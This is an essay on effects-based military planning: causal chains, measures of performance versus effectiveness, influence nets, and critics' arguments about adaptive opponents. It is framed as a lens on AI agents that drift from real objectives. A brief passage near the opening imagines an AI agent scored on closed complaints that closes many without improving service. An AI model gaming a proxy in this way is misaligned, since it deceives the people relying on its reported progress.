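# AI agents that reach measurable subgoals but miss the real objective: the evidence from effects-based operations

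## Objectives, subgoals and effects-based operations

Effects-based operations (EBO) is a method of military planning that starts from the effects a commander wants to have on an adversary and works back to the actions expected to cause them. Planners reasoned this way before the term existed. In 1943 American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in Germany, because planners expected a shortage of bearings to cripple the production of aircraft and tanks. The bombs did heavy damage, but German officials drew on stocks, moved production elsewhere and redesigned machines to need fewer bearings. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, in its *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), found no evidence that the attacks had a measurable effect on essential war production.

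Military planners have argued for decades over how a campaign can hit its targets without achieving its objective. Researchers who build AI agents, which are software that pursues a task through a long series of actions it chooses itself, now face a version of the same problem. For example, an agent told to improve a company's customer service, and scored on how many complaints it closes, can close many complaints without improving service for any customer.

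### The terms, with a blackout as the example

Suppose an air force cuts off a capital city's electricity to make the government there negotiate. The air force is the agent, and its own government is the principal, the person or body the agent works for. The objective is the outcome the principal really wants, which here is talks that lead to a settlement. The blackout is a subgoal, an intermediate result that planners pursue because they expect it to lead to the objective. Military planners call such a result an effect.

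Actions, effects and objectives are easy to confuse. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-02, Strategic Attack* (2025) illustrates the difference with a bombed command post. Destroying the post is the action, disrupting the enemy's command is the effect, and the objective is an enemy that can no longer control its forces. According to the doctrine, the same distinctions are much harder to draw for a whole campaign.

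A causal chain is the series of causes and effects that planners assume will lead from an action to the objective. In the bombing example, strikes disable substations, the city loses power, residents and officials suffer and press their leaders, and the leaders decide that talking is better than holding out. Long chains are fragile because every link must hold. *Chaos versus Predictability* (Kelly and Kilcullen, 2004) lists what Winston Churchill's plan to knock Turkey out of the First World War through the Dardanelles strait required: the forts had to stop firing, the ships had to get through, the bombardment of Constantinople had to succeed, Turkish resolve had to collapse, the Balkan states had to change their allegiances, and Austria-Hungary had to turn its attention to the Balkans. If each of these six links had independently had a 0.8 probability of holding, the probability of the whole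 chain holding would have been 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The 0.8 is only an illustration and is probably too high, since at least three of the links needed a country to react in one particular way.

Planners track progress along the chain with two kinds of measure. A measure of performance, such as the number of substations hit, shows whether the crews carried out an action. A measure of effectiveness, such as the share of the city without power, shows whether the action changed the situation as intended. The U.S. Air Force notes that a measure of effectiveness at a lower level may become a measure of performance at a higher one. For the engineers who picked the substations, the power cut is proof that they picked well. For the diplomats, it shows only that the air force did its part, and they need some other sign, perhaps a message through a mediator or softer demands.

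A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the objective. If each morning the staff reports the percentage of the city in darkness as a sign of how close the government is to negotiating, that percentage is a proxy.

Drift is a growing gap between success on the subgoals and progress towards the objective. Suppose 40% of the city is dark after one week, 70% after three and 95% after six. Each briefing looks better than the last, but over the same period the government has stopped taking mediators' calls. If the bombs had missed the substations, the plan would also have failed, but anyone reading the figures could have seen that.

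### Why plan through subgoals at all

The usual argument for subgoals is that the objective alone gives planners too little guidance. The result tends to come late. A government may hold out for months and concede in a day, and the U.S. Air Force warns that effects in a complex system can build up unseen until the system fails all at once. Until then, a commander who watches only for surrender can't tell whether the campaign is working. Each war also ends only once, so planners have no series of similar endings to learn from.

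Sometimes nobody can measure the real objective, or say afterwards what brought it about. Davis (2001), in *Effects-Based Operations*, a study for the research organisation RAND, observes that we may never know precisely why the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic gave in to NATO in the Kosovo war of 1999. The bombing was getting more effective, ground forces were preparing to invade, domestic politics had become worrying, and Milosevic may just have been tired. Even the verdict on the bombing of Schweinfurt depends on what is measured. The U.S. Air Force faults the Bombing Survey for relying mostly on production figures, which left out indirect effects such as Germany diverting resources to air defence.

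AI agents rely on subgoals for much the same reasons. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. If the score arrives only when a long task succeeds, an untrained agent will almost never receive one and will have little to learn from, so developers often score intermediate steps as well. A deployed agent told to keep a piece of software reliable for a year also needs subgoals, because it cannot observe the coming year. It relies instead on tests that it can run today.

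### From Warden's rings to the 2008 order

The hope of defeating a country by striking a few vital points is about as old as the aeroplane. *Effects-Based Operations* (Deptula, 2001) traces it to Lord Montague, who in 1909 spoke of crippling a nation by attacking "nerve centers" like London. Kelly and Kilcullen see a closer precursor in Soviet theorists of the 1920s and 1930s, who regarded an army as a system that would collapse once an attacker broke the links between its parts. The American movement grew out of the Vietnam War. Davis calls it a revolt of the war fighters, led by young Air Force officers who were appalled by how their seniors had used airpower there and meant to do better when their turn came.

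Colonel John Warden, who ran a Pentagon planning cell named Checkmate, gave them a model of an enemy state as five concentric rings. The leadership was at the centre, then essential industries such as electricity and oil, then transport, then the population and, outermost, the armed forces. Air campaigns had usually started with the outer ring and worked inward. Warden wanted to strike the centre directly and paralyse the rest.

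David Deptula, a lieutenant colonel in Warden's cell, became the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. Correll (2013), in *The Assault on EBO*, reports that Deptula's initial attack plan had a column labelled "effects". Writing down the intended effect changed how much bombing planners considered enough. Deptula argues that if planners can silence the air defences around Baghdad by shutting down the grid that powers them, they need not destroy every radar and missile battery, and can use the force they save against other targets. The plan for the first 24 hours listed 152 targets across the country, more than the whole Eighth Air Force had hit in 1942 and 1943 combined. The quick victory that followed established the method's reputation.

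An air force might bomb the same substations to blind a capital's radars, as in Baghdad, or to bring its government to the negotiating table. Blinding the radars takes only a few physical steps, through the power cables, while getting the government to negotiate depends on what frightened or angry people decide to do. Davis likewise distinguishes physical effects, such as damage and disruption, from behavioural ones, such as demoralising, confusing or persuading people. The U.S. Air Force is wary of seeking behavioural effects on a population. It warns that strikes meant to cause unrest depend on social variables outside military control and can have the opposite effect.

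As the idea spread, it became broader and vaguer. Ten years after the Gulf War, Davis found no agreed definition and proposed one that covered direct, indirect and cascading effects produced by military, diplomatic, psychological or economic means. Davis also explicitly included probability in the definition, which few other writers on EBO had done.

US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed concepts for all the services, took up EBO around the same time and added two techniques. In system-of-systems analysis, its staff mapped an adversary as a set of linked political, military, economic, social and other systems, and looked for the nodes whose loss would affect the others. In operational net assessment, they pooled this knowledge and linked possible actions to expected effects. Deptula complained that the command had turned a way of thinking into a checklist of dozens of steps.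 Correll, a former editor of *Air Force Magazine* who tells the story from the Air Force's side, stresses that the command made these additions over the Air Force's objections. The Air Force's criticism is more credible because Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who fought EBO longest, also thought that Joint Forces Command's variant had done the most damage.

General James Mattis took over U.S. Joint Forces Command (USJFCOM) in November 2007. In August 2008 he announced, in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, that the command would no longer "use, sponsor, or export" the terms and concepts of effects-based operations, operational net assessment or system-of-systems analysis, chiefly because he considered war too unpredictable for them. The order was influential throughout the American forces and among allies, but as Correll points out, Mattis had no authority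 to rewrite joint doctrine, let alone the Air Force's own.

The Air Force has recently been dropping the term "effects-based approach to operations" while keeping the idea. In January 2025 it renamed the approach "The Airman's Perspective" and moved it to the publication on planning, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-0, Operations*. On 4 August the LeMay Center, which writes the service's doctrine, released a new publication on strategic attack that also drops the term. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-02, Strategic Attack* lists "effects-based and objectives-based principles of targeting" as the replacement. Planners who follow the new text still begin with the objective and work backward through effects to tasks.

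### Closed systems and systems that adapt

Mattis did accept that effects-based thinking had helped with targeting against well-defined closed systems, such as power grids, road networks and railways. Davis had already drawn finer distinctions. Davis calls a target system closed if it cannot effectively draw on outside resources to change, and open if it can. Davis also distinguishes systems that have only preprogrammed alternatives from those that can adapt creatively. Combining the two distinctions gives four classes. Davis lists them without examples, but a city under attack could provide examples of all four.

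| | Preprogrammed adaptation | Creative adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | The city's grid over a few days, with relays that reroute current by fixed rules | A surrounded garrison that gets no supplies and builds generators out of truck engines |
| **Open** | A grid that automatically imports power from a neighbouring country when supply drops | The government, which can ask allies for fuel, move its ministries and blame the enemy for the dark |

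The classes differ in how much a planner can work out beforehand. For the grid over a few days, an engineer with a good wiring diagram can calculate which substations matter and check the answer the next night by seeing which districts are dark. Preprogrammed responses complicate the calculation, but anyone who learns the relay settings can include them. A planner can't list all of the government's responses in advance, because its ministers will think of some only after the power fails.

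A damaged power system is nearly closed in the first week, but it opens over several months as repair crews bring in transformers from abroad and improvise around the damage. Davis records a similar response in 1991, when coalition aircraft destroyed the bridges on the Iraqi army's supply lines and the Iraqis found ways around them. The planners of the Schweinfurt raids assumed that the enemy would not react, and the U.S. Air Force now teaches the case as a warning against that assumption.

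In an adaptive environment, other actors observe what the agent does and change their behaviour in response. Some AI agents rarely work in one. An agent that repairs a program on an isolated machine works in a nearly closed system, because the program does not adapt to the agent's repairs. By contrast, an agent that sets prices for a shop works among competitors and customers who react to its prices.

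### Four explanations of drift

People who agree that drift happens disagree about its cause and therefore its remedy. Some, most prominently Deptula, trust in better causal models. They expect planners who understand how an adversary's systems depend on one another to be able to work back from the objective to the right actions. Kelly and Kilcullen, and later Mattis, hold that such models fail for adaptive systems no matter how much work goes into them, because opponents choose their responses freely and nobody can calculate those choices in advance. Others blame the measures, because agents push up whatever number their principal judges them by and would drift even with a sound causal model. A fourth group accepts that opponents adapt and concludes that planners must estimate how others will react to each action before choosing one.

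## The case for planning backwards from effects

Advocates of better causal models usually begin by criticizing target lists. In older air campaign planning, staff received a list of targets, assigned aircraft to each one and crossed off whatever was destroyed, without having to ask what the destruction was for. A bridge listed because enemy tanks would need it could still be on the list a week after the tanks had crossed.

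In *Modeling Support of Effects-Based Operations in War Games*, Wagenhals and Levis (2002), two engineers who built planning software at George Mason University, describe how planning works when it starts from effects. Planners still keep a target list, but they rewrite it as the desired effects appear or fail to appear. The list can include the contents of the enemy's communications as well as its weapons, and planners weigh bombing against diplomacy and humanitarian aid. Starting from an effect can also avoid unnecessary strikes, because the commander has a reason to stop bombing once the effect is achieved, even if targets remain on the list. In Deptula's example, planners could leave the Baghdad radars standing once the grid was down.

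Even planners who distrust causal models rely on them. A general who orders strikes on an enemy army's fuel depots assumes that the army has no other fuel, that it needs to move, and that its leaders will give in once it can't move. If the staff write those assumptions down, an officer who knows about a pipeline can object before the aircraft take off.

In *Influencing Global Situations*, Rosen and Smith thought that American security analysts far too rarely recorded how they reached their conclusions. When experts met to discuss a crisis, one participant typically wrote the report, and almost nobody kept a record of the sources, assumptions and reasoning behind it. People presenting computer models similarly glossed over the inputs and internal rules. Rosen and Smith give the example of analysts who judge that a leader has no aggressive intentions, but a crisis breaks out anyway because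 the leader is not in control of events. If the analysts have written down "the leader controls the army" as an assumption, their successors can find the mistake. Making assumptions explicit in this way may be the best argument for effects-based operations (EBO), because it is useful even when the causal theory is wrong.

### Aiming at a range of outcomes

In *Complexity, Networking, and Effects-Based Operations* (2005), Edward Smith, a strategist at Boeing, defines EBO as coordinated sets of actions that shape the behaviour of friends, enemies and neutrals. Anyone who observes an action may react to it, including the public at home, and the same action never sets off exactly the same cascade twice. Smith therefore wants planners to narrow the range of likely behaviour and does not expect them to forecast a single outcome. This is a more modest aim than critics often attribute to EBO, which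 they picture as a search for one strike with one certain effect.

One human decision is enough to make a whole process complex, but many of the other steps may still be simple. Planners using this method can therefore take the process apart, calculate the simple steps and save their judgement for the rest. To predict whether an adversary will notice a fleet leaving port, for example, they can roughly count the adversary's reconnaissance aircraft and look up what the sensors detect. What the adversary's commanders will tell the crews to look for depends on the situation and on the commanders themselves, though their behaviour in past crises gives some guidance. Smith argues that planners can combine the count with this history to reduce the probable reactions to a fairly small number.

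Smith also argues that institutions choose from a limited, slowly changing set of responses that have worked before. This is a serious argument for EBO because it makes their responses easier to predict. A ministry that rationed fuel in every earlier blackout will probably begin by rationing fuel in the next one. The argument is weaker in a war for the government's survival, where the old responses may already have failed.

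Smith then traces the effects upwards from a single fight to the wider war. Soldiers shoot a sniper, and the other insurgents in the building panic and withdraw. Similar fights clear the neighbourhood, calm neighbourhoods allow reconstruction to start, and several such areas amount to progress in the war. Smith calls the results at successive levels "essentially additive", with failures counted against successes. Drift occurs when they don't add up. If clearing the street turns its residents against the soldiers, the staff can weigh that loss against the gain only if they have measured both, and an empty building is usually easier to record than resentment.

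### Working back from the adversary's decision

Wagenhals and Levis turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation. Their program, CAESAR II/EB, used an influence net, a diagram of causes and effects with estimated strengths. Each node is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the capital has no power", and arrows run from causes to effects. The program used the diagram to calculate how likely an outcome was given a set of actions.

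The analysts build the net backwards, starting with the decisions they want the adversary to make and those they fear. For the blackout in the capital, they want the decision "the government opens talks". They then ask which beliefs its leaders would consider when deciding, perhaps that they cannot restore the power, that their allies will not rescue them, and that they could hold talks without losing office. For each belief, they ask what could strengthen or weaken it, and they continue until they reach beliefs that their own side's actions can influence. They add the available actions only after this, placing them all at the opposite edge of the diagram and connecting them forwards.

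The most useful discovery in this example is the leaders' fear of losing office. It would never appear on a target list, and more darkness might well make it worse. Elder and Levis later used influence nets to study Russian pressure on neighbouring countries, and *A Gray Zone Challenge* explains why such beliefs matter. Leaders compare what they expect to gain and lose by acting with what they expect to gain and lose by holding back. A threat can fail even against leaders who expect to lose by defying it, if they expect to lose more by giving way.

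The arrows in these nets never form a loop. They run from one side's actions to the other side's decision, so the nets represent the adversary as a set of beliefs, without a plan of its own (later causal models of games include such a plan). To represent a countermove, a staff must revise the net or add a node for a response that someone has already thought of.

Once the diagram is complete, experts give each arrow two strengths between −1 and +1, h for when the cause is true and g for when it is false. Rosen and Smith ask them whether the effect would become more likely, less likely or neither if the cause were certainly true, and then if it were certainly false. Planners need both answers because they use the net to explore changes, such as the lights coming back on, though experts sometimes wonder why they should give both when they already know whether the cause is true. The experts also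 give each effect a baseline probability, which is how likely it would be without any of the influences in the diagram.

Influence nets require far fewer estimates from experts than ordinary Bayesian networks, which also link causes to effects by probabilities. In an ordinary Bayesian network, experts must estimate a separate probability for every combination of causes, so an effect with ten causes, each true or false, needs 1,024 probabilities. An influence net needs two strengths per cause and one baseline, or 21 numbers. Haider and Zaidi (2004), in *Transforming Timed Influence Nets into Time Sliced Bayesian Networks*, recommend influence nets for subjects such as human reactions and beliefs, where nobody has the data to estimate the full set of probabilities.

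### From strengths to probabilities

A formula called CAST, short for "causal strength", turns the experts' numbers into probabilities. Levis (2010), in *Computational Modeling of Cultural Dimensions in Adversary Organizations*, gives it in two steps. For each cause, the program takes h if the cause is true and g if it is false. It then calculates two products:

- A = the product of (1 − strength) over all influences that favour the effect
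- B = the product of (1 − strength) over all influences against it, ignoring their minus signs

If one side has no influences, its product is 1. The net influence is

H = (B − A) ÷ (the larger of A and B).

The program then moves the baseline towards certainty or impossibility by that fraction:

- if H is positive, probability = baseline + H × (1 − baseline)
- if H is negative, probability = baseline + H × baseline

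Suppose the baseline probability that the government opens talks is 0.3. The blackout favours talks with a strength of +0.6, and a promise of help from the government's allies works against talks with a strength of −0.4. If both are true, A is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and B is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The net influence is (0.6 − 0.4) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33, and the probability of talks is 0.3 + 0.33 × 0.7, or about 0.53.

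To cover the other cases, suppose the experts also set g at −0.5 for the blackout and +0.2 for the allies' promise. The five invented numbers then give four probabilities.

| Blackout | Allies promise help | Net influence | Probability of talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | +0.68 | 0.78 |
| Yes | Yes | +0.33 | 0.53 |
| No | No | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.70 | 0.09 |

If planners give the blackout a 0.9 chance of success and the allies a 0.5 chance of promising help, the program weights the four cases by these probabilities and calculates a 0.60 chance of talks. It then uses that figure to calculate the probability of whatever the talks would influence next.

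The results look more precise than they are. If an expert had put the strength of the blackout at 0.5 instead of 0.6, the 0.53 in the second row would have been 0.42. At 0.7, it would have been 0.65. Probably no one knows a foreign cabinet well enough to choose between 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

The modeller also chooses the formula. *On Extending Temporal Models in Timed Influence Networks* (Zaidi, Levis and Papantoni-Kazakos, 2009) lists several alternatives to CAST, including a weighted average of the strengths. In the simplest version, with equal weights, +0.6 and −0.4 average to +0.1, and the probability of talks is 0.37 instead of 0.53.

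Levis also acknowledges that the earlier influence nets broke a basic law of probability. An event's overall probability must equal the average of its probabilities in the separate cases, weighted by how likely each case is. The formula uses the baseline as the overall probability, but in the example it is 0.3 and the weighted average is 0.60. The corrected theory removes the conflict by calculating the baseline from the strengths and the likelihood of each cause. The overall probability of talks in the example then becomes 0.89, even though the experts' opinions about the blackout and the allies are unchanged.

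The ranking of the cases is much more stable. CAST, the weighted average and the corrected version all put the four rows of the table in the same order, with a blackout and no help from allies as the most promising case. Such a net can help a planner decide whether to spend the next month on the power grid or on the allies. Levis and colleagues mostly recommend it for comparisons of this kind. Elder and Levis write that such models can be quite effective for comparing plans "provided the relationships between potential actions and the effects are well understood". Critics of EBO deny that planners can ever meet that condition for a cabinet under attack.

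The software also let planners study timing. They gave each arrow a delay, and the program calculated how the probabilities would change from day to day. In one of Wagenhals and Levis's examples, a country called Red has invaded a neighbour, and a coalition called Blue considers six actions to make Red stop and negotiate without using weapons of mass destruction. The probability that Red uses the weapons falls at first, then rises again before it settles at a very low level. A planner who looked only at the final figure would miss this dangerous period, which Blue might be able to avoid by taking the same actions in a different order.

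Rosen and Smith's program, SIAM, let experts override a calculated probability by hand if it disagreed with their intuition. Planners could also use the override to ask what would follow if some intermediate event became certain. The program marked the altered node with a yellow border so that nobody would mistake it for a calculated result. But the override could weaken the discipline of writing a theory down, because a group that overrides whatever surprises it will end up with a detailed model of what it already believed.

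### A chain in which every link must hold

A much simpler model shows what planners learn, and fail to learn, from early success. Suppose the campaign against the grid can work in only one way. The strikes disable the substations (probability 0.95), the city then stays dark (0.8), residents and officials then press their leaders (0.6), and the leaders then open talks (0.5). Each figure is the probability of a step given that the previous one has happened. The numbers are invented, but they fall as the chain moves from machines to people, as they probably would in a real campaign. The probability that the whole chain holds is

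0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.228, or about 0.23.

As observers confirm each step, the forecast changes as follows.

| Latest step confirmed | Probability of talks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| The strikes disabled the substations | 0.24 |
| The city has stayed dark | 0.30 |
| Residents and officials are pressing their leaders | 0.50 |

The air force can photograph the substations the next morning. If every one of them is in ruins, the probability of talks has risen by only about one percentage point, because the strikes were always likely to work. If the strikes had failed, the probability would have fallen to zero. A commander can therefore learn from measures of performance that a plan has failed, but they are a poor guide to whether it is succeeding. Reports of pressure on the leaders would be far more useful, but they are also much harder to get.

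Supporters of EBO could reply that no sensible plan depends on a single chain, which is why their nets combine bombing with sanctions and diplomacy. A second, independent route with the same chance of success would raise the probability that at least one works to 0.40. However, both routes are likely to end with the same people making the same decision. Suppose the leaders would agree to talks only half the time, however many kinds of pressure they were under. A second route would raise the probability only from 0.23 to 0.35, and no number of routes could raise it above 0.5.

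### The Global war games

The Naval War College tried out the CAESAR II/EB software in Global, a large war game in which one team played the American-led side, another played the adversary, and umpires decided the results. In 2000 the software team found that it could achieve little by joining a game others had already designed. In 2001 it took part from the planning stage, months before play began.

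For the 2001 game, the War College organised its battle plan around six effects. Some were decisions, such as "Red decides against further aggression", and others were physical events, such as the departure of Red's forces from an occupied country. Staffs broke each effect down into missions and each mission into tasks. The software team built four large models of the plan before the game and six smaller ones during play.

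One of the large models estimated the probability that Red would decide to stop its aggression, which was initially 0.25. Information operations, meant to convince Red that the coalition had the will and the support to fight, raised it to 0.48. With all the available actions, including sanctions, United Nations resolutions and the movement of forces into the region, it reached 0.87. The team also calculated that the influence of information operations on days 3, 8 and 12 would start to accumulate by day 12 and reach its full extent only on day 25. If the estimated delays were right, knowing them might have kept a commander who expected results within two weeks from giving up too early.

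During play, the team joined a cell of specialists that advised the commander on how Red might react. The cell's leader described the day's urgent problems at eight in the morning. The team worked with the specialists to turn these problems into questions, built or adapted an influence net by about noon, and posted the results at half past one. Wagenhals and Levis report that the team could generally answer in time.

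They are less sure that the answers reached anyone who could use them. So much information was circulating that the right commander might never see a given result, and most of the operations staff had not yet learned to ask for this kind of analysis. The cell leader's direct recommendations had more influence than the software's output.

A more serious problem was that the team had too few people to follow the game and update the planning models, so it could not detect drift by assessing the coalition's progress towards the six effects. More staff would have solved only part of the problem. Haider and Zaidi explain that, except in special cases, this type of influence net could not take in new evidence while a plan was under way. They proposed converting the nets into another kind of network that could.

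Wagenhals and Levis concluded that the games had verified the value of their approach. Their evidence is that the team could build the models in time, and that the models helped planners concentrate on effects and timing. They do not compare any of the probabilities with what the Red team then decided. A single comparison would have proved little, because a forecast of 0.87 is compatible with either outcome. To find out whether such forecasts are reliable, someone would have to collect many of them and check whether the events rated at 0.87 happened about 87% of the time.

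Nearly a decade later, Levis's final report to the Air Force still contained no record of successful forecasts from influence nets. By then the group had distributed a successor program, Pythia, widely among military and intelligence organisations, and had built nets for settings including roadside bombs in Iraq's Diyala province and the conflict in East Timor. It had also combined influence nets with models of organisations and social networks to study a crisis between India and Pakistan. Levis wrote that analysts had used this combined approach to explore possible outcomes, but that "it has not been used to predict outcomes". His remark does not cover influence nets used on their own.

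### What AI and causal inference could add

A lack of time and staff largely held the team back in 2001, and AI can now make up for much of it. A planning model took three to five days to build and analyse. Levis later reported that many experts had trouble expressing what they knew as an influence net, and colleagues tried to help with ready-made templates and software that extracted relationships from texts. A current language model can read thousands of reports, interview the experts in ordinary language and draft a net within minutes. It can also revise the net every night as news arrives, which the small team in Global could not do.

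The other hope is to replace the experts' guesses with estimates from data. This requires causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating what an action changes from what merely tends to accompany it. For example, commanders usually bomb where resistance is strongest, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed districts could make bombing appear to cause resistance even if it has no effect. An analyst needs either districts that were alike before the bombing or a defensible model of how the commanders chose their targets.

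*Strategic Counterfactual Modeling of Deep-Target Airstrike Systems via Intervention-Aware Spatio-Causal Graph Networks* (2025) applies this thinking to air strikes on deeply buried nuclear facilities. It starts from a premise very close to Deptula's, that damage to a structure does not by itself determine a strike's strategic effect. The proposed model therefore links the choice of weapon, timing and route to the depth and layers of the bunker, and then to how long the nuclear programme is delayed. A planner could use such a model to ask counterfactual questions, such as how much longer the delay would have been with a different weapon.

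A delay in months is a better measure than a count of destroyed buildings, because it is closer to what the attacker wants. It is still a subgoal if the attacker's objective is that the country never builds a bomb. The country's leaders may respond to a two-year delay by negotiating, or by moving their facilities deeper underground and working harder on a bomb. A model can learn a lot about concrete and explosives from engineering tests, but there is little data on how governments respond to these attacks, because countries have bombed one another's nuclear facilities only a handful of times.

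The four-link chain gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If AI made the physical steps certain, so that the strikes never failed and the city always stayed dark, the probability of talks would rise from 0.23 to 0.30. If planners instead left the bombing as it was and raised the probability of each of the two human steps by 0.1, to 0.7 and 0.6, the probability of talks would rise slightly more, to 0.32.

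AI could also make it practical to test the forecasts. In a game like Global, staff with automated tools could record hundreds of predictions about intermediate steps, such as whether a ministry will ration fuel by Friday or an ally will send generators, and then count how many came true. There would still be too few forecasts of a final surrender to score this way, but planners would learn how far along the chain of effects they could trust their models.

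## The case that adaptive opponents defeat causal plans

Critics of effects-based operations (EBO) expect even the best causal model to fail at the links that depend on people. A government under attack can change its behaviour once its leaders work out what the attacker wants, whereas a power grid behaves the same way whether or not anyone has modelled it.

Kelly and Kilcullen made this case in *Chaos versus Predictability*, published in the Australian Army's journal in 2004, four years before Mattis quoted them in his order. They start from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who described war as a clash of wills, and point out that supporters of EBO generally accept Clausewitz too. They argue that planners can't reliably predict how a society will respond to an attack, and probably can't do the analysis needed to choose the right attack.

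Later critics added that EBO moved decisions up to headquarters and used terms that many officers could not follow. Both complaints are about organisation, and a better-run headquarters might avoid them while using the same models. It would still face the objections about prediction and knowledge, because those concern causal modelling itself.

### Why human responses are hard to predict

Kelly and Kilcullen describe an effects-based attack as a kind of message. Planners who cause a blackout hope to tell a government's ministers that holding out will hurt more than negotiating. The message works only if the ministers understand it and weigh losses and gains roughly as the attacker expects. In Somalia in 1993, American forces tried to show restraint early in their mission, and the clan leader Mohammed Farah Aideed took it as weakness. Democracies also send conflicting messages, since the enemy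 can watch opposition politicians demand an end to the bombing while the air force is trying to show resolve.

A single action also affects many people. Kelly and Kilcullen imagine a guerrilla hiding in a cave who is also somebody's husband, brother or cousin. To predict the effects of killing him, planners would have to know everyone in the cave and all the family loyalties outside it. A staff that counted dead guerrillas would record the killing as progress even if three of his cousins took up arms because of it.

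Mattis wrote that "it is not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome of an action", because the enemy adapts and the number of variables is infinite. Taken literally, this would rule out predicting that a bomb will cut a power line, and Mattis did not think such predictions were impossible. His main concern was the enemy's free will, which he thought no amount of technology or training could make predictable. But free choice alone doesn't make people unpredictable. Commuters choose freely when to leave home, and traffic engineers still forecast the rush hour quite well. An enemy is harder to forecast partly because, unlike commuters, it gains from surprising the forecaster.

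Milan Vego, a professor at the Naval War College who criticised EBO in Joint Force Quarterly, thought that its planners treated the enemy as essentially passive. He also argued that a system as a whole usually behaves differently from the sum of its parts. This is a problem for Smith's view that local successes add up to progress in the war. If ten neighbourhoods become quiet, peace may be closer, or the insurgents may have moved to another neighbourhood.

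Davis wanted EBO to work, and he gave the most careful explanation of why it is difficult. War takes place in a complex adaptive system, in which many actors keep reassessing their situation, changing their minds and adjusting to one another. Davis points to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the reasoning of President Kennedy and his advisers shifted with the order of events, the vividness of particular facts, tiredness and chance. An analyst who had modelled their thinking perfectly on one day could have been wrong about it two days later.

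Planners also see many of these changes late, or only through indirect signs. A cabinet might decide in the second week of a blackout never to negotiate, and the attacker might not learn of it until the fifth week, from a diplomat's remark. Until then, the planners would be working with an outdated model of the cabinet.

Causes also combine, so no single one explains the result. Milosevic, for example, gave in to NATO under several pressures at once, including bombing and preparations for an invasion. Planners who credited the bombing alone would expect it to work on the next leader without the threat of invasion. In *From Effects-Based Operations to Effects-Based Force*, a doctoral thesis on causality in war, Jobbágy (2009) adds that a cause is easy to relate to its effect only when the two are closely linked. The further apart they are, the more other factors an investigator has to consider.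 A military staff can therefore learn which bombs cut the power much faster than it can learn what makes governments negotiate.

### The four-link chain when the government responds

In the earlier calculation, the campaign against the grid had about a 0.23 chance of leading to talks. The four probabilities were fixed, as though the government would do nothing to help itself. Now suppose that it brings in generators and spare transformers, which cuts the chance that the city stays dark from 0.8 to 0.3. Its leaders also promise in public never to give in, which cuts the chance that pressure on them leads to talks from 0.5 to 0.2. The chance of success becomes

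0.95 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.034, or about 0.03.

In 100 such campaigns, the strikes would still disable the substations in about 95, and the air force would report success at that first step. But talks would open in only about 3 campaigns, down from 23. Either response alone would have cut the number to about 9.

| Latest step confirmed | Planners' original forecast | Chance of talks after the government responds |
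|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| The strikes disabled the substations | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| The city has stayed dark | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Residents and officials are pressing their leaders | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Planners who missed the government's response would see photographs of ruined substations and estimate the chance of talks at 0.24, about six times too high. More photographs of the substations would not correct this estimate, because the government responded at later steps in the causal chain. Pictures of the city at night would reveal the generators within days. The leaders' resolve would be harder to see, and the attackers might not discover it until they proposed talks.

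These figures are invented, like the original ones. A response could also help the attacker if, for example, the government's allies tired of paying for generators and urged it to negotiate. But a government that wants to hold out will look for responses that weaken the plan, so planners should expect their original forecast to be too high more often than too low.

### The knowledge that planners would need

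Joint Forces Command responded to uncertainty by collecting more information. In an article on military planning in the journal *Prism*, Gregor lists "knowledge superiority" as one of the four main components of the effects-based approach, along with planning, execution and the assessment of effects. Staff were supposed to gain this superiority through operational net assessment, the command's method of pooling knowledge about an adversary's linked systems.

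Van Riper, the retired Marine general, used chess to argue that no staff could ever know enough. Chess has only 64 squares, 32 pieces and fixed rules, yet by the estimate he gave there are 10¹²⁸ possible games, far more than there are atoms in the universe. An economy has many more parts, so he concluded that no computer could follow an action through all its consequences. But chess programs beat every human player without listing all possible games. They look some way ahead, choose a good move and calculate again after the opponent replies. His argument counts against a plan that fixes every move in advance, but not against one that planners recalculate as they go.

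His other, stronger argument is that the connections in a society keep changing, and people often replace broken ones, whereas those in a power grid stay roughly where they were when the analyst drew the diagram. A staff could spend months mapping which merchants supply a militia, only for the militia to change suppliers after the first strike.

The attacker's own side is hard to coordinate as well. Advocates of EBO wanted to combine bombing with diplomacy, information and economic pressure. Kelly and Kilcullen observe that governments have enormous trouble coordinating their departments even on problems like salt in farmland or river flow. They doubt that a coalition of governments could do better on terrorists or weapons of mass destruction. Mattis was more worried about headquarters, where he thought EBO had created a harmful demand for information. A commander who waits for complete information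 may act too late, because the enemy can change the situation in the meantime.

### Complaints about command and vocabulary

Mattis listed nine objections to EBO, which he attributed to the Army, the Marine Corps and other observers. Four of them concern causal modelling:

- It assumes more predictability than anyone can achieve.
- It cannot correctly anticipate how complex systems, such as a leadership or a society, will react.
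- It requires more knowledge of the enemy than anyone can get.
- It neglects human factors such as passion, imagination and willpower.

The other five concern organisation. Critics thought the method was too prescriptive and overengineered, encouraged micromanagement from headquarters, put staffs in charge instead of commanders, failed to give subordinates clear and timely direction, and relied on confusing terms.

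EBO's terminology was easy to criticize. Van Riper noticed that official examples of an "effect" were often just tasks in the past tense, so that "defeat Red's attack" became "defeated Red's attack". Vego cited an Israeli division in 2006 whose orders called for "swarmed, multi-dimensional, and simultaneous attacks" but did not clearly state its mission. Even a planner who had used parts of EBO in Iraq, and defended them in Armed Forces Journal's *Live on EBO*, admitted that some of the terms had confused colleagues. But the planner also found that the method had helped bring in tools besides force, such as money and police training, and had made the staff try to assess its progress.

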